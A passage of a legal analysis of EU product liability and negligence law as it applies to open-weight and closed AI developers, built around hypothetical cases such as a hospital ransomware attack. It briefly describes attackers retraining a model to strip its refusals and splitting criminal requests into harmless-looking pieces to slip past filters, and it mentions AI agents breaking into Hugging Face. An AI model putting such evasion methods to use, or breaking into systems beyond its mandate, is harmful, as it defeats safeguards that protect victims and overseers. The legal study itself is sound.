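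The directive accounts for some misuse, but its examples are a machine operator who loses concentration and the foreseeable behaviour of children. For the presumption about obvious malfunctions, recital 46 describes foreseeable use in terms of "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". An attack on a hospital is not lawful, even though it is predictable in general terms.

The injured patient could argue instead that the model is defective because its safeguards are weak. The public might be entitled to expect that a model sold to anyone will refuse to write ransomware, even if someone splits the job into harmless-looking requests. This argument might succeed against Cobalt, which can update its filters as criminals find ways round them. Opal would reply that its model refused criminal requests until the attackers retrained it, so the dangerous version didn't exist at release. The patient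 could answer that Opal released a model whose refusals were too easy to remove. But no developer has a general way to prevent their removal, and a court that accepted this argument would have to treat almost every capable open-weight model as defective.

The claim would be easier to prove if the developer had broken a specific safety rule. In the Cobalt version of the intimate-images case, the victim could argue that Cobalt broke the AI Omnibus's ban by failing to use adequate safeguards. If the ban counts as a mandatory product safety rule meant to prevent psychological harm, the court would presume a defect. Wagner points out that the directive is inconsistent here, because one article treats a breach of safety law as a defect in itself and another only as grounds for presuming one. The Court of Justice will have to decide which applies. Neither rule would help the victim much against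 Opal if the ban doesn't cover weights published on their own. For most deliberate misuse, a negligence claim fits better, because the court would examine what the developer did as well as the safety of its product.

### National laws and older weights

Member states have to put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. Germany's parliament scheduled its vote for 8 October (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*) and passed the law that week (press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026). From 9 December, the German rules cover apps, other software and AI systems (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). Austria is late. Consultation on its draft ended on 12 November, and as of 4 December the government still hadn't sent a bill to parliament (Januschewsky, 2026, blog post *Neue Produkthaftung*).

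If a country misses the deadline, a victim generally can't sue a private company directly under the directive. National courts must interpret their existing law in line with the directive as far as possible, and the victim may be able to claim against the state for its delay.

Member states can't widen or narrow the open-source exclusion, because the directive normally forbids stricter or looser national rules. The German government's bill kept the exclusion and, following recital 15, added a sentence exempting non-commercial open-source developers when someone else builds their software into a product. National laws are likely to differ more on the state-of-knowledge defence and causation. A member state can keep an existing rule that denies manufacturers this defence, or introduce one for particular types of product. National law also governs most questions of causation.

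The 1985 directive still governs products placed on the market before 9 December 2026. It doesn't mention software, and lawyers have long disagreed about whether software counts as a product. It also lacks the new directive's disclosure duty and presumptions, so someone harmed by an older model could have a much harder case to prove. The 1985 directive is probably the one that applies to the weights of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi K3 and every other model already published, even if someone first downloads them in 2028. A claimant could argue that each download is a new product, but the new directive defines placing on the market as the first time a product is made available in the EU, and the developer published the file only once.

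A company that puts old weights into a new app falls under the new rules, because the app is a new product and its maker is responsible for the components it chose. Closed models will also move to the new rules over time, because an update that substantially modifies a model makes it a new product. But the original developer of an old open-weight model can stay under the 1985 directive for as long as people keep using the same file.

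## Can a victim sue an open-weight developer for negligence?

A victim can sue, but a claim over deliberate misuse will often fail. The victim has to prove that the developer acted carelessly and that this caused the damage. If criminals ran a downloaded copy, it can be hard to prove even which model they used. *Mapping Generative AI rules and liability scenarios in the AI Act* (Rodríguez de Las Heras Ballell, 2025) points out that the Act has no liability rules for damage, so these claims depend on national law. Opal and Cobalt would probably not have to pay for the hospital attack as described so far, but Cobalt could easily become liable if it had ignored a warning about the attackers' accounts.

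### Fault in three countries

The main rules for negligence claims are section 823 of the German Civil Code, Articles 1240 and 1241 of the French Civil Code, and Article 6:162 of the Dutch Civil Code.

| | Germany | France | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the victim must show | The defendant carelessly harmed someone's life, health, property or another protected right | The defendant's careless act caused damage | The defendant is to blame for infringing a right, breaking a statutory duty or failing to take the care society expects |
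| Purely financial loss | Usually not covered, unless the defendant broke a law that protects the victim | Covered | Covered, if the rule the defendant broke protects against it |
| Link to the damage | The damage must be reasonably probable and of the kind the duty exists to prevent | The link must be direct and certain | The damage would not have happened otherwise, and a court can reasonably attribute it to the defendant |

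All three systems cover the patient's lasting injury. The hospital can claim its lost millions more easily in France and the Netherlands than in Germany. Some German courts have treated destroyed data as damage to the disk that held it, which might help the hospital recover the cost of restoring its records and some of the losses that followed.

### What would count as carelessness?

In Germany, anyone who creates a source of danger must take the precautions that a sensible person would consider sufficient to protect others. Dutch courts use a similar test from a 1965 case in which a delivery man left a cellar hatch open in an Amsterdam café and a customer fell in. The Supreme Court considered how likely people were to overlook the hatch, how likely an accident was, how serious it could be, and how much trouble preventing it would have been.

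If a court applied these factors to Opal, the first three would count against it. Someone will almost certainly remove the model's refusals, and an attack on a hospital can kill people. The dispute would be about precautions. Opal could train away the refusals itself and test what the model can then do, give security companies early access, or delay the release. These measures cost little compared with training a large model. Keeping the weights private would have a much greater downside, because clinics and researchers would also lose the model, and a court should take that into account.

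Courts also look at what other companies do. Lawfare, a US legal publication, notes that American courts treat failure to follow safety-oriented industry standards as strong evidence of negligence. In 2025 Opal could have pointed to a fairly low standard. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models about as capable as OpenAI's gpt-oss within weeks of its release, without presenting comparable evaluations. By January 2027 that defence would be weaker, because Opal would know about OpenAI's worst-case test, the Code of Practice and DeepSeek's new release policy. Even a common practice can be careless, so Opal couldn't escape liability just by showing that its competitors tested as little as it did.

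### Does a developer answer for someone else's crime?

In all three countries, a defendant can be liable without knowing exactly how the harm will happen, as long as harm of roughly that kind was foreseeable. It isn't enough that Opal could foresee some crime, since the maker of any general-purpose tool can foresee that. But ransomware attacks on hospitals are a familiar crime, so a developer whose model is good at hacking would struggle to call one unforeseeable.

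Opal would also argue that the criminals caused the damage, not Opal. A German criminal case shows that this argument can fail. In 2016 a gunman killed nine people in Munich with a pistol he had bought through a hidden internet forum. According to UNODC's *LG München I, Urteil vom 19.01.2018, 12 KLs 111 Js 239798/16*, the seller had joined the forum out of a sense of adventure and a passion for collecting. The court convicted him of negligent homicide. *Strafbarkeit wegen fahrlässiger Tötung und fahrlässiger Körperverletzung durch illegalen Verkauf von Waffen*, a case note, records the court's holding that the seller could be responsible even though the deaths resulted directly from another person's deliberate act, which he couldn't control.

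Another German court sentenced the forum's operator to six years in prison. DW reports that the judge saw nothing wrong with the idea of a platform for anonymous communication, but considered the dangers obvious even to "the simplest of minds". The operator had claimed he assumed the guns on his site were fakes.

These convictions are of limited help to a victim because both men were involved in an illegal gun trade, whereas Opal published a lawful product with many good uses. German civil courts also refuse some claims when a defendant only gave others an opportunity to do damage. In a 1972 case, a driver caused a crash that blocked a road, and impatient motorists drove round it over the pavement and cycle path. The Federal Court of Justice held that the driver did not have to pay for the damage they did.

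A Dutch civil case is more useful to victims. In 2011 a man shot dead six people and injured sixteen in a shopping centre in Alphen aan den Rijn. The police had given him a gun permit although they knew he had been compulsorily admitted to a psychiatric hospital. In 2019 the Supreme Court held the police liable to the victims, according to Stibbe's *Dutch national police service liable for unlawful granting of firearms permit*. The court did not limit the claim to deaths and injuries, so shop owners could also seek compensation, although a later court could still reject some of their losses as too remote. Payment was slow even after the ruling. The foundation handling the claims had fully settled 32 cases by 2021, according to the government's answers to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament.

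The police had broken a specific duty to refuse the permit, but no comparable rule required Opal to keep its weights private. To use this case against Opal, a victim would first have to show that the release itself was careless.

### Proving that the model made a difference

The hospital must first prove that the attackers used Opal's model. The weights might be on the attackers' computers, but the police never identify the group, so they can't seize the computers. The program that locked the records might contain clues about which model wrote it, but different language models often produce similar code. The hospital's claim against Opal would probably fail at this stage.

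If the victim could prove which model the criminals used, Opal would argue that they could have used another one. The Dutch police similarly argued that the gunman would have bought illegal weapons if they had refused the permit. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because the police showed only that he could have done so, not that he would have. A court that followed this reasoning would expect Opal to produce evidence that this particular group would have used another model. Opal might have such evidence if an equally capable model was already available to download and the group had used it before. Opal's argument would be much weaker if its model was the first downloadable one that could carry out the whole attack.

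If the evidence instead narrows the source to three open-weight models but doesn't show which one the attackers used, Dutch law might still help the hospital. In 1992 the Dutch Supreme Court let women harmed by the drug DES claim their full loss from any one of several manufacturers, although they couldn't prove whose pills their mothers had taken. The hospital could use this approach only if all three developers had released their models carelessly. If two of them had tested properly, the hospital would have to prove that the attackers used the third developer's model.

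Cobalt may have logs that show exactly what the criminals asked for, but the hospital has to obtain them. The disclosure rules of the Product Liability Directive don't apply to its negligence claim. A French judge can order a company to preserve or hand over evidence before a lawsuit begins. German courts can order a party to produce documents, but the claimant must identify them fairly precisely, which is difficult if it has never seen them. If Cobalt is based in the United States, the hospital can also ask an American federal court to order disclosure for use in its European case. The hospital could use the same procedure to seek Opal's internal test results, which may be the best evidence of what Opal knew before release.

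Kai Zenner, an adviser to a member of the European Parliament, argues in an article for CEPA that some valid claims never reach court, and others become years-long disputes over evidence, because victims lack access to logs and model documentation. He supports new EU liability rules, but this problem also exists under the current ones.

Even with the logs, the hospital must show that reasonable monitoring would have stopped the attack. The criminals disguised the work as harmless requests, so Cobalt might have missed it despite taking proper care. French courts can sometimes compensate a victim for losing a chance to avoid harm. If better monitoring would have had a 30% chance of preventing a €4 million loss, a French court could award €1.2 million. German courts generally don't divide liability this way, so on the same evidence the hospital could recover the full €4 million or nothing.

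### Can a breach of the AI Act support a claim?

Section 823(2) of the German Civil Code lets victims claim damages from someone who breaks a "protective statute", a rule meant to protect individuals as well as the public. Such a claim can cover purely financial loss, so it could help the hospital.

Hacker (2023) pointed out in *The European AI Liability Directives* that the draft AI Act gave people affected by AI no individual rights. The final Act lets them ask for an explanation of some decisions but doesn't expressly let them claim damages.

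EU law sometimes requires member states to allow such claims anyway. Sierek, in *Private Enforcement als Innovationshemmnis?*, reviews the decisions of the EU's Court of Justice, which are hard to reconcile. The court let a private company enforce EU rules on fruit labelling, and in a case about diesel emissions it required member states to let car buyers claim damages from manufacturers. But in a case about TÜV Rheinland, a German product-testing company, it left compensation to national law, even though the rules protected individuals. Sierek concludes that member states must allow claims for damages when regulators can't detect breaches well enough, or when a rule creates duties between private parties and would be ineffective without such claims. He lists Article 53 of the AI Act, but not Article 55, among the likely examples.

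Even then, only some victims may be able to sue. Sierek's main example is Article 13, which requires makers of high-risk systems to help deployers understand the systems' output. Most German legal writers treat it as a protective statute. He disagrees, because a maker would then owe a huge number of strangers damages for their financial losses. He thinks deployers' claims under their licence contracts are enough, and that such contracts exist even when a system is free and open-source.

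On this reasoning, Article 53 would mainly protect the people its duties are meant to benefit, such as system builders and perhaps copyright holders. If Cobalt knew that its model often missed heart attacks in women and left this out of its documents, the triage start-up might have a claim. The hospital probably wouldn't, because better documents would not have stopped the ransomware attack. If Opal qualifies for the open-source exemption, the start-up has no such claim against it.

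Article 55, which requires developers of systemic-risk models to assess and reduce their risks, is a stronger basis for the patient's claim. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to public health and safety. The AI Office has few staff and will miss some breaches, which is one of Sierek's reasons for allowing private claims. However, the definition also refers to society as a whole, so a court might decide that the duty protects only the general public.

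The Dutch Supreme Court faced the same problem in the shooting case. The lower court had held that the gun law protected society, not individuals' financial interests. It relied on *Duwbak Linda*, in which the state did not have to compensate the victims after an officially certified ship sank. The Supreme Court disagreed because the strict permit system for guns was also meant to protect individuals. Like the gun law, Article 55 addresses severe danger, but the AI Act doesn't require a permit to publish a model. A claim for the patient's injury therefore seems plausible, while one for the hospital's financial losses is much weaker.

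French courts generally treat breaking a legal duty as fault, so a French victim could argue less about whom Article 55 protects and would mainly have to prove causation. Even in Germany, a developer that skipped the tests Article 55 requires would struggle to persuade a court that it had taken reasonable care.

The AI Omnibus's ban on non-consensual sexual images is an easier case. It plainly protects the people in the pictures, and Sierek lists Article 5, which contains the Act's bans, among the provisions that should support private claims. The former colleague could rely on the ban against Cobalt if Cobalt lacked adequate safeguards. A claim against Opal would first have to overcome the argument that the ban doesn't cover weights published on their own.

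### Do open developers face less liability?

Some writers think responsibility should depend on control. *Responsibility follows control*, an essay on open-weight models, would hold developers responsible for training and release, product builders for permissions and deployment, and users for deliberate misuse. The International Center for Law & Economics, a US think tank, similarly recommends that developers have a duty to take whatever measures against foreseeable risks are reasonable given how much control they have over users.

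This approach would protect Opal from claims that it should have watched or blocked the criminals, but not from claims that it published the weights carelessly, because Opal had full control over the decision to publish them.

In *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, Choi (2026) argues that openness shouldn't affect the liability rule. He compares special treatment for open-source AI to the discredited idea that charities should be immune from lawsuits because they do good. A charitable hospital still has to take reasonable care of its patients, and Choi thinks a developer that gives its model away must also take reasonable care.

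Ketan Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor, also thinks negligence law should apply to open releases. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* stresses that a developer can't undo them. An earlier summary of the article in The ALI Adviser argues that only negligence law is broad enough to cover the main ways AI can cause harm, including open release and poor security for weights. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to strict liability partly because courts can consider a model's benefits to people other than its developer. Both scholars write mainly about American law, but European courts ask similar questions about reasonable care.

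A closed developer has more opportunities to act carelessly after release. The American lawsuits Ramakrishnan discusses show how its own records can become evidence against it. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in California in August 2025, the parents of a teenager who killed himself allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm but that the company failed to step in. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida ruled in 2025 that most of a mother's claims over her son's suicide could go ahead. Both cases concern chatbots that the companies ran on their own services, where they could have interrupted a conversation, whereas a developer of downloaded weights would not have users' messages to flag.

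Cobalt can't safely avoid this problem by keeping no logs, because a court might consider it careless not to monitor a service that can help with hacking. Good logs can also help Cobalt prove it acted quickly. Opal faces a similar problem with testing. If it discovers that its model is dangerous and publishes the weights anyway, its report could become the victim's best evidence. Ramakrishnan warns that the prospect of lawsuits may discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks, so he wants regulators or independent experts to make sure they do both before anyone is harmed.

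Open-weight developers probably face less liability for everyday misuse, but they could face more for an exceptionally dangerous release, because new victims could still sue over it years later.

### Who pays for the hospital attack?

On the original facts, the hospital and its patient probably can't recover anything from Opal. They can't prove that the attackers used Opal's model, and there is no evidence that Opal skipped reasonable tests. Their claim against Cobalt probably fails too, because the attackers used false names and made requests that looked harmless.

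| What the evidence shows | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Opal tested a retrained version before release and found that it added little to what attackers could already download | Opal isn't liable |
| Opal's tests showed that its model could carry out attacks no other downloadable model could, and it published the weights without further precautions | Opal may be liable, if the victims can prove that the attackers used the model |
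| Cobalt had reasonable monitoring but missed the disguised requests | Cobalt isn't liable |
| A security company warned Cobalt about the accounts a week before the attack, and Cobalt left them open | Cobalt is probably liable, if closing them would have prevented the attack |

The same reasoning applies if the model is in the systemic-risk tier, but both developers would then find it harder to justify weak testing. A court could reduce the hospital's compensation if its own security was poor. Either developer could cite the NCSC's advice on good security practice. The patient isn't to blame for the hospital's security and might have a better claim against the hospital than against either developer.

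### Suing a developer abroad

A victim can sue an EU-based developer in its home country or where the damage occurred. If the developer is based outside the EU, national rules determine which courts can hear the case. A German court can generally hear a claim over an injury in Germany, and French citizens can usually sue a foreign defendant in France. The hospital would therefore not have to sue in California or Hangzhou.

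Under the EU's Rome II Regulation, courts normally apply the law of the country where the damage occurs, even if the defendant acted elsewhere. A German court would apply German law to a patient's injury in Munich, although Opal uploaded the weights in California. It may still consider Californian safety rules when judging how carefully Opal acted. Rome II doesn't cover violations of privacy and personality rights, so national rules would decide which law applies to much of the claim over the sexual images.

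Collecting the money could be harder than winning the case. A judgment from one EU country is enforceable in the others without a new trial, so a developer with a bank account in Ireland would probably have to pay. In the United States, enforcement depends on state law. California has a statute for enforcing foreign money judgments, but its courts won't enforce one if the foreign court lacked jurisdiction over the defendant. Opal could argue that it did nothing in Germany except make a file available for download there. That argument would be stronger if Opal had no European customers and didn't take part in the German trial.

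Chinese courts enforce foreign judgments under a treaty or on the basis of reciprocity, which means they must be satisfied that the other country would enforce Chinese judgments. France has a treaty with China that covers civil judgments. Germany doesn't, so a German victim would have to rely on reciprocity. Even so, private victims have a better chance of enforcing a judgment in foreign courts than the Commission has of collecting its fines there, because courts generally don't collect another government's penalties.

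### What a licence disclaimer can do

Open-weight licences usually state that the model comes without a warranty and that the developer isn't liable for damage. This doesn't defeat an injured patient's negligence claim, because she never accepted the licence. It doesn't defeat a product liability claim either. A disclaimer may still work as a warning. If Opal's documents clearly advised against medical use, that could help show that Opal took some care. A ban on criminal use would help less, because it does little to deter criminals.

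The hospital's position would be slightly different if its IT staff had downloaded Opal's model to look for weaknesses in the network. They would have accepted the licence, and Opal might try to use the disclaimer against the hospital. A court would probably reject that argument for the ransomware attack, because the damage came from the criminals' copy of the model, not the hospital's.

Disclaimers matter more to the triage start-up, which did accept the licence. The Apache 2.0 licence excludes most liability except where the law requires it, such as for deliberate and grossly negligent acts. German law doesn't let a company exclude liability in advance for harm it causes intentionally, and it restricts what standard terms can exclude. However, German lawyers often compare free software to a gift, and a giver is usually liable to the recipient only for intent or gross negligence. The start-up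 might therefore have only a weak claim against Opal even without a disclaimer.

Cobalt can negotiate its terms with each customer. MLex reported in 2024 that AI companies might ask businesses that use their models to give up the right to recover compensation they have paid to victims. Zenner also warns that start-ups may have to accept responsibility for harm from a model they have adapted. If the heart-attack patient sued only the start-up, valid terms of this kind would prevent it from recovering part of the compensation from Cobalt.

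## What liability rules could close the gap?

No single liability rule would work in all three cases. Some rules would make Opal pay for a careless or unusually dangerous release, but the hospital would still have to prove that the attackers used Opal's model. A compensation fund could pay without that proof, but it would do little to make developers more careful. The EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, which was meant to make AI claims easier to win, would have helped very little against Opal, and the Commission withdrew it in 2025.

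### What the AI Liability Directive would have changed

The Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in September 2022 for claims that depend on fault. National law would still have defined fault, but the directive would have made it easier for victims to get evidence and prove causation.

Article 3, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)496*, would have let courts order a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk AI system that a victim suspected of causing damage. The victim could apply before suing, but only if the company had already refused to provide the evidence and the victim could show that the claim was plausible. If the company disobeyed the order during a lawsuit, the court would presume that it had broken the relevant duty of care.

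Article 4 dealt with causation. A victim may be able to prove that a company was careless without being able to show how this affected a complex system's output. The court would have presumed that link if the victim met these conditions:

- The company had broken a duty directly meant to prevent this kind of damage.
- The breach was reasonably likely to have influenced the output.
- The output had caused the damage.

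The company could rebut the presumption. If the system wasn't high-risk, the presumption applied only where the court found the link excessively difficult to prove.

If the triage start-up had broken a rule requiring it to test its app on women's symptoms, the patient would have had to prove that the company skipped the test and that the app's answer led to her injury. She would not have had to prove how the missing test had changed the answer.

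Even this claim might have failed. The July 2024 draft, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), says the directive needn't cover damage that results from a person's own assessment when the AI only gave advice, because such damage is easy to trace to a human decision. The start-up could have argued that the patient read the advice and decided for herself to stay at home. The draft's reasoning makes sense for a doctor who consults an app, but much less for a patient who has nothing else to rely on.

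### Why it would barely have touched Opal

The directive's disclosure duty covered only high-risk systems, and a general-purpose language model isn't one. The hospital therefore could not have used the duty to obtain Opal's pre-release test results or Cobalt's logs.

In the triage case, the app itself might have counted as high-risk. A court could then also have ordered evidence from companies outside the lawsuit, but the 2024 draft limited this to companies that the AI Act already required to keep records. If Opal qualified for the open-source exemption, it would have had no technical file to disclose. A company also had to hand over only evidence "at its disposal", so Opal could not have been made to produce usage logs.

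The presumption of causation would have helped the hospital just as little. It connected a company's carelessness to an AI system's output, but the hospital can't prove which model produced the output. In an example from the 2024 draft, breaching a duty to file documents with the authorities would not trigger the presumption in a claim for physical injury. Most of Opal's duties under Article 53 of the AI Act are of that kind.

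In the intimate-images case, the link between the man's conduct and the damage is obvious without a presumption. The victim's difficulty is finding the hobbyist, and the directive offered no help with that. It also did not change the hosting site's protection under the Digital Services Act.

Parliament's experts found the proposal too weak. *Proposal for a directive on adapting non-contractual civil liability rules* (Hacker, 2024) recommended extending the directive to general-purpose AI and eventually replacing it with a regulation on liability for all software. According to Inside Privacy's *The EU Considers Changing the EU AI Liability Directive*, the study's recommendations would also have covered violations of personality rights and purely financial losses, which matter to the former colleague and the hospital. Under the extended directive, Cobalt might have had to produce its logs and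 Opal its test results.

*Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (Bertolini, 2025), a later study for Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee, was harsher about the proposed directive. Bertolini argued that victims would have to prove a great deal to gain a small advantage, and he expected courts to fall back on familiar national rules. He thought adopting the directive unchanged would be worse than withdrawing it, because adoption would leave national laws just as varied and make a better EU law harder to pass.

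### Why the Commission gave up

On 11 February 2025 the Commission announced plans to withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive, citing "no foreseeable agreement". The announcement followed a speech in Paris in which US Vice President JD Vance criticised European AI regulation. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) says American opposition may have influenced the decision, but notes that the proposal's prospects were poor before the speech.

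The Commission's Henna Virkkunen also justified scrapping the directive on the grounds that it would have led to different rules in different member states, according to IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025). The directive did allow countries to keep rules more favourable to victims. But without it, courts still apply 27 national systems of negligence law, so her argument supports a regulation that applies directly everywhere better than it supports doing nothing. The Brussels think tank CEPS called for such a regulation two weeks after the announcement, in *An AI Liability Regulation would complete the EU's AI strategy* (2025).

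Parliament was divided too. Its Internal Market Committee rejected the proposal by 32 votes to 15 in May 2025 (Agence Europe, *MEPs deem directive on AI liability "premature" and "superfluous"*). Axel Voss, the German conservative in charge of the file, warned of a "Wild West" approach to liability, according to Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*. The withdrawal became official in October 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*. In December the Legal Affairs Committee voted not to challenge it in court (Digital Policy Alert, *European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*).

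### The October 2026 debate

Members of the European Parliament returned to the subject on 22 October 2026, during a debate on global AI rules. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the Maltese Socialist Alex Agius Saliba calling the withdrawal "a big mistake" and urging the Commission to bring the directive back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted a liability act that also covers the testing and development of AI. She argued that everyone expects the manufacturer to pay if a phone charger explodes.

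The comparison works well for the triage app, which failed while a patient was using it as intended. It works less well for the hospital attack, because the language model did what the criminals had retrained it to do.

Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member who helped lead Parliament's work on the AI Omnibus, replied that the EU already had a full set of rules in the AI Act. According to Soares (2026), in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*, she accused the Socialists and Greens of living on a "different planet" while European developers fell behind American and Chinese ones. Voss, also on the centre-right, instead proposed an international inspection regime modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, with mandatory tests before AI systems reach the market, incident notification and liability requirements.

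Jozef Síkela, answering for the Commission, said it had supported the directive but met "big reluctance by the Council", where national governments are represented, and had not expected an agreement soon. He added that the AI Act and the revised Product Liability Directive already cover some aspects of liability. Virkkunen had gone further at the Dublin summit the week before. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that she repeatedly described the AI Act as sufficient for the risks of autonomous AI agents.

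Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the AI Act, had already made the obvious objection that fines punish companies but don't compensate victims. Kokalari's and Virkkunen's argument is therefore mainly about prevention. Síkela's point about the governments is harder to answer, because Parliament can't adopt a liability law without the Council.

Some pressure for new rules comes from outside Europe. Stanciuc writes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In the US Congress, Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a bipartisan Senate push for civil and criminal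 liability when people misuse advanced models. Such liability would address deliberate misuse much more directly than the EU's abandoned directive.

### Strict liability for the most capable models

Under strict liability for AI models, victims would have to prove only that the model caused the damage, not that there was a defect or carelessness. The Future of Life Institute proposed this for general-purpose AI in Fernandez (2023), *FLI Position on adapting Non-Contractual Civil Liability Rules to Artificial Intelligence*, which argues that victims know far less than developers about how a model works. Judges would also struggle to decide how much care is enough, because even experts have no agreed standard for a safe model.

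Fernandez set the threshold at 10^23 FLOP, which would have covered Meta's Llama 2 in 2023 and would cover many models today. A narrower rule could use the AI Act's systemic-risk tier to cover only the most capable models. Opal's language model falls between Fernandez's threshold and the compute threshold for that tier. Opal would therefore be strictly liable under Fernandez's rule, but would be strictly liable under the narrower rule only if the Commission designated the model as posing systemic risk.

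The European Parliament called for another kind of strict liability in October 2020, in a resolution that Voss drafted. It would have applied to the "operators" of high-risk systems, with unavoidable outside events as the only defence. Bertolini writes that it would have capped compensation at €2 million for death or injury, and at €1 million for damage to property or for serious non-physical harm that leads to a financial loss. People injured by the same operation of a system would have had to share the €2 million. Fernandez opposes any cap.

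Bertolini wants to revive this model in a simpler form. One party that controls a high-risk system and profits from it would compensate the victim, then recover money from others in the supply chain. The triage patient would have an easy claim against the start-up once the high-risk rules applied to its app.

But making whoever controls a system liable is a poor way to reach an open-weight developer. The 2020 resolution included companies that supply data and essential support to a system "on a continuous basis". That describes Cobalt, which runs its model for every customer. Opal gives no such support to people who download its weights, and the criminals who attack the hospital are the operators of their own copy. For systems that were not high-risk, the resolution would also have made an operator pay for harm caused by someone who interfered with the system and could not be found or could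 not pay. The hospital might be able to use this rule against Cobalt, if a court treated the disguised requests as interference, but not against Opal.

Fernandez's version would reach Opal. Its main weakness is that it could also stop useful releases, since a developer would have to pay for harm from every copy while earning nothing from most of them. In an earlier article, Hacker (2022) proposed a more cautious rule that would have applied high-risk liability to general-purpose models only in specific high-risk uses.

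### The economic dispute in numbers

Suppose Opal would earn €50 million from a release, mostly by selling hosting. Clinics, researchers and other users would gain €500 million, and the expected harm to victims is €200 million. The release would be worth a net €350 million to society, but if Opal had to pay for all the harm, it would expect to lose €150 million and would keep the weights private.

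Now suppose other people gain only €100 million from the model. The release would then cost society €50 million more than it brings in. Without liability, Opal would still publish the weights because it would earn the same €50 million. Full liability would stop the release, which in this case would be the better outcome.

| In millions of euros | Useful release | Harmful release |
|---|---|---|
| Opal's earnings | 50 | 50 |
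| Benefit to others | 500 | 100 |
| Expected harm | 200 | 200 |
| Net value to society | +350 | −50 |
| Opal's result without liability | +50, so it publishes | +50, so it publishes |
| Opal's result with full liability | −150, so it doesn't publish | −150, so it doesn't publish |

Opal's earnings and costs are identical in both cases, so no rule based only on the harm can distinguish them. A liability cap doesn't help, because with a €40 million cap, for example, Opal would keep €10 million either way and publish both models.

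Full liability is also harder on open developers than on closed ones. Suppose Cobalt offered the same model through its service and earned €250 million. Its customers would gain €200 million after paying, and because Cobalt could block some criminals, expected harm would be €150 million. Cobalt could pay for all the harm and still make €100 million. Its service would be worth €300 million to society, slightly less than Opal's release, but under full liability only Cobalt would go ahead. Some would welcome this because it rewards the developer that can intervene. Others would object that the rule favours Cobalt mainly because it charges for benefits that Opal gives away.

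If Cobalt's service replaced the open release, society would lose €50 million instead of €350 million. The cost of discouraging open release therefore depends a lot on whether closed models can do the same work. Closed models often can't serve hospitals that must keep data on their own machines or researchers who need to study the weights.

A negligence rule has a different flaw. If Opal could spend €10 million on tests and safeguards that reduce the expected harm from €200 million to €160 million, a court would expect it to do so. Opal would then earn €40 million and publish in both cases, although the harmful release would still leave society €20 million worse off. People who only have to be careful may still do too much of a dangerous activity, a point for which Fernandez cites a 2021 CERRE report. This is one reason why most countries impose strict liability on drivers.

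A court could avoid that result by asking whether a careful developer would have released the model at all. It would then need to estimate the benefits to everyone who downloads the weights, the harm from misuse and the value of closed alternatives. Nobody knows these figures, and both sides tend to choose estimates that suit their argument. The disagreement over strict liability is largely about whether it is worse to lose a useful model or to be unable to withdraw a harmful one.

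Some evidence suggests that companies want clearer rules. The 2024 draft of the directive cites a 2020 survey in which 43% of companies that planned to adopt AI but hadn't yet named liability as the most relevant external obstacle. It also cites a study for the Commission estimating that common rules would add between €500 million and €1.1 billion to the value of the EU's AI market. Those figures support harmonised rules, but they don't show that strict liability would be better than negligence, or that either would be good for open-weight developers.

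### A duty of care with set tests

Legislators could spare judges some of this guesswork by listing what a careful developer must do before publishing weights. Opal might have to run a worst-case test like OpenAI's, compare the results with those of models people can already download, and have outsiders check the results. A court would treat Opal as careless if it skipped a required test, but would normally accept that it had taken enough care if it passed and disclosed everything it knew.

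Bertolini's second choice, after strict liability, is close to this. He would keep fault as the basis of liability for high-risk systems but define it objectively, in line with the AI Act's requirements. Voss's proposal to combine mandatory tests with liability is broadly similar, although he made it for AI systems in general and as part of an international regime. Either idea would have to be extended to cover the release of a general-purpose model.

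Such a rule would address part of Fernandez's complaint about judges, because the developer and the court would know the standard in advance. It would also apply at the last moment when Opal can prevent copying. A company that can afford to train a leading model could afford to comply, and legislators could exempt small companies.

The tests are the weak point. A list written in 2027 could be badly out of date by 2028, because an attacker may find a better way to retrain the model. Developers would also have a reason to train for the listed tests and ignore other dangers. The AI Office could update the list every few months, though it would need far more staff to do this well. Legislators could also deny protection from liability to a developer that passed every test but knew of a danger the tests had missed.

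Even a release without any testing would not lead to compensation if the hospital couldn't show whose model the attackers used.

### Reversed burdens of proof

With a reversed burden of proof, the developer has to prove that it took enough care, rather than the victim proving that it didn't. Fernandez recommends keeping fault liability for high-risk systems that aren't general-purpose, but with the burden reversed. Linklaters' *Tackling AI liability* reports that Parliament's 2024 study considered a wider range of presumptions of negligence, alongside strict liability with caps.

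This would work better against Opal than the withdrawn directive's disclosure duty. Opal knows how it tested the model before release, whatever happens to the copies afterwards. Without records of those tests, it would probably lose on the question of fault, so it would have a reason to document its work even where the AI Act doesn't require it.

Reversing the burden on causation would be much harder to defend. Cobalt could search its logs to show that the hospital's attackers had never used its service, but Opal cannot prove the same about millions of downloaded copies. If the law presumed that its model was involved, Opal could have to pay for attacks that criminals carried out with DeepSeek's or Moonshot's models. Victims would tend to sue whichever open-weight developer had the most money.

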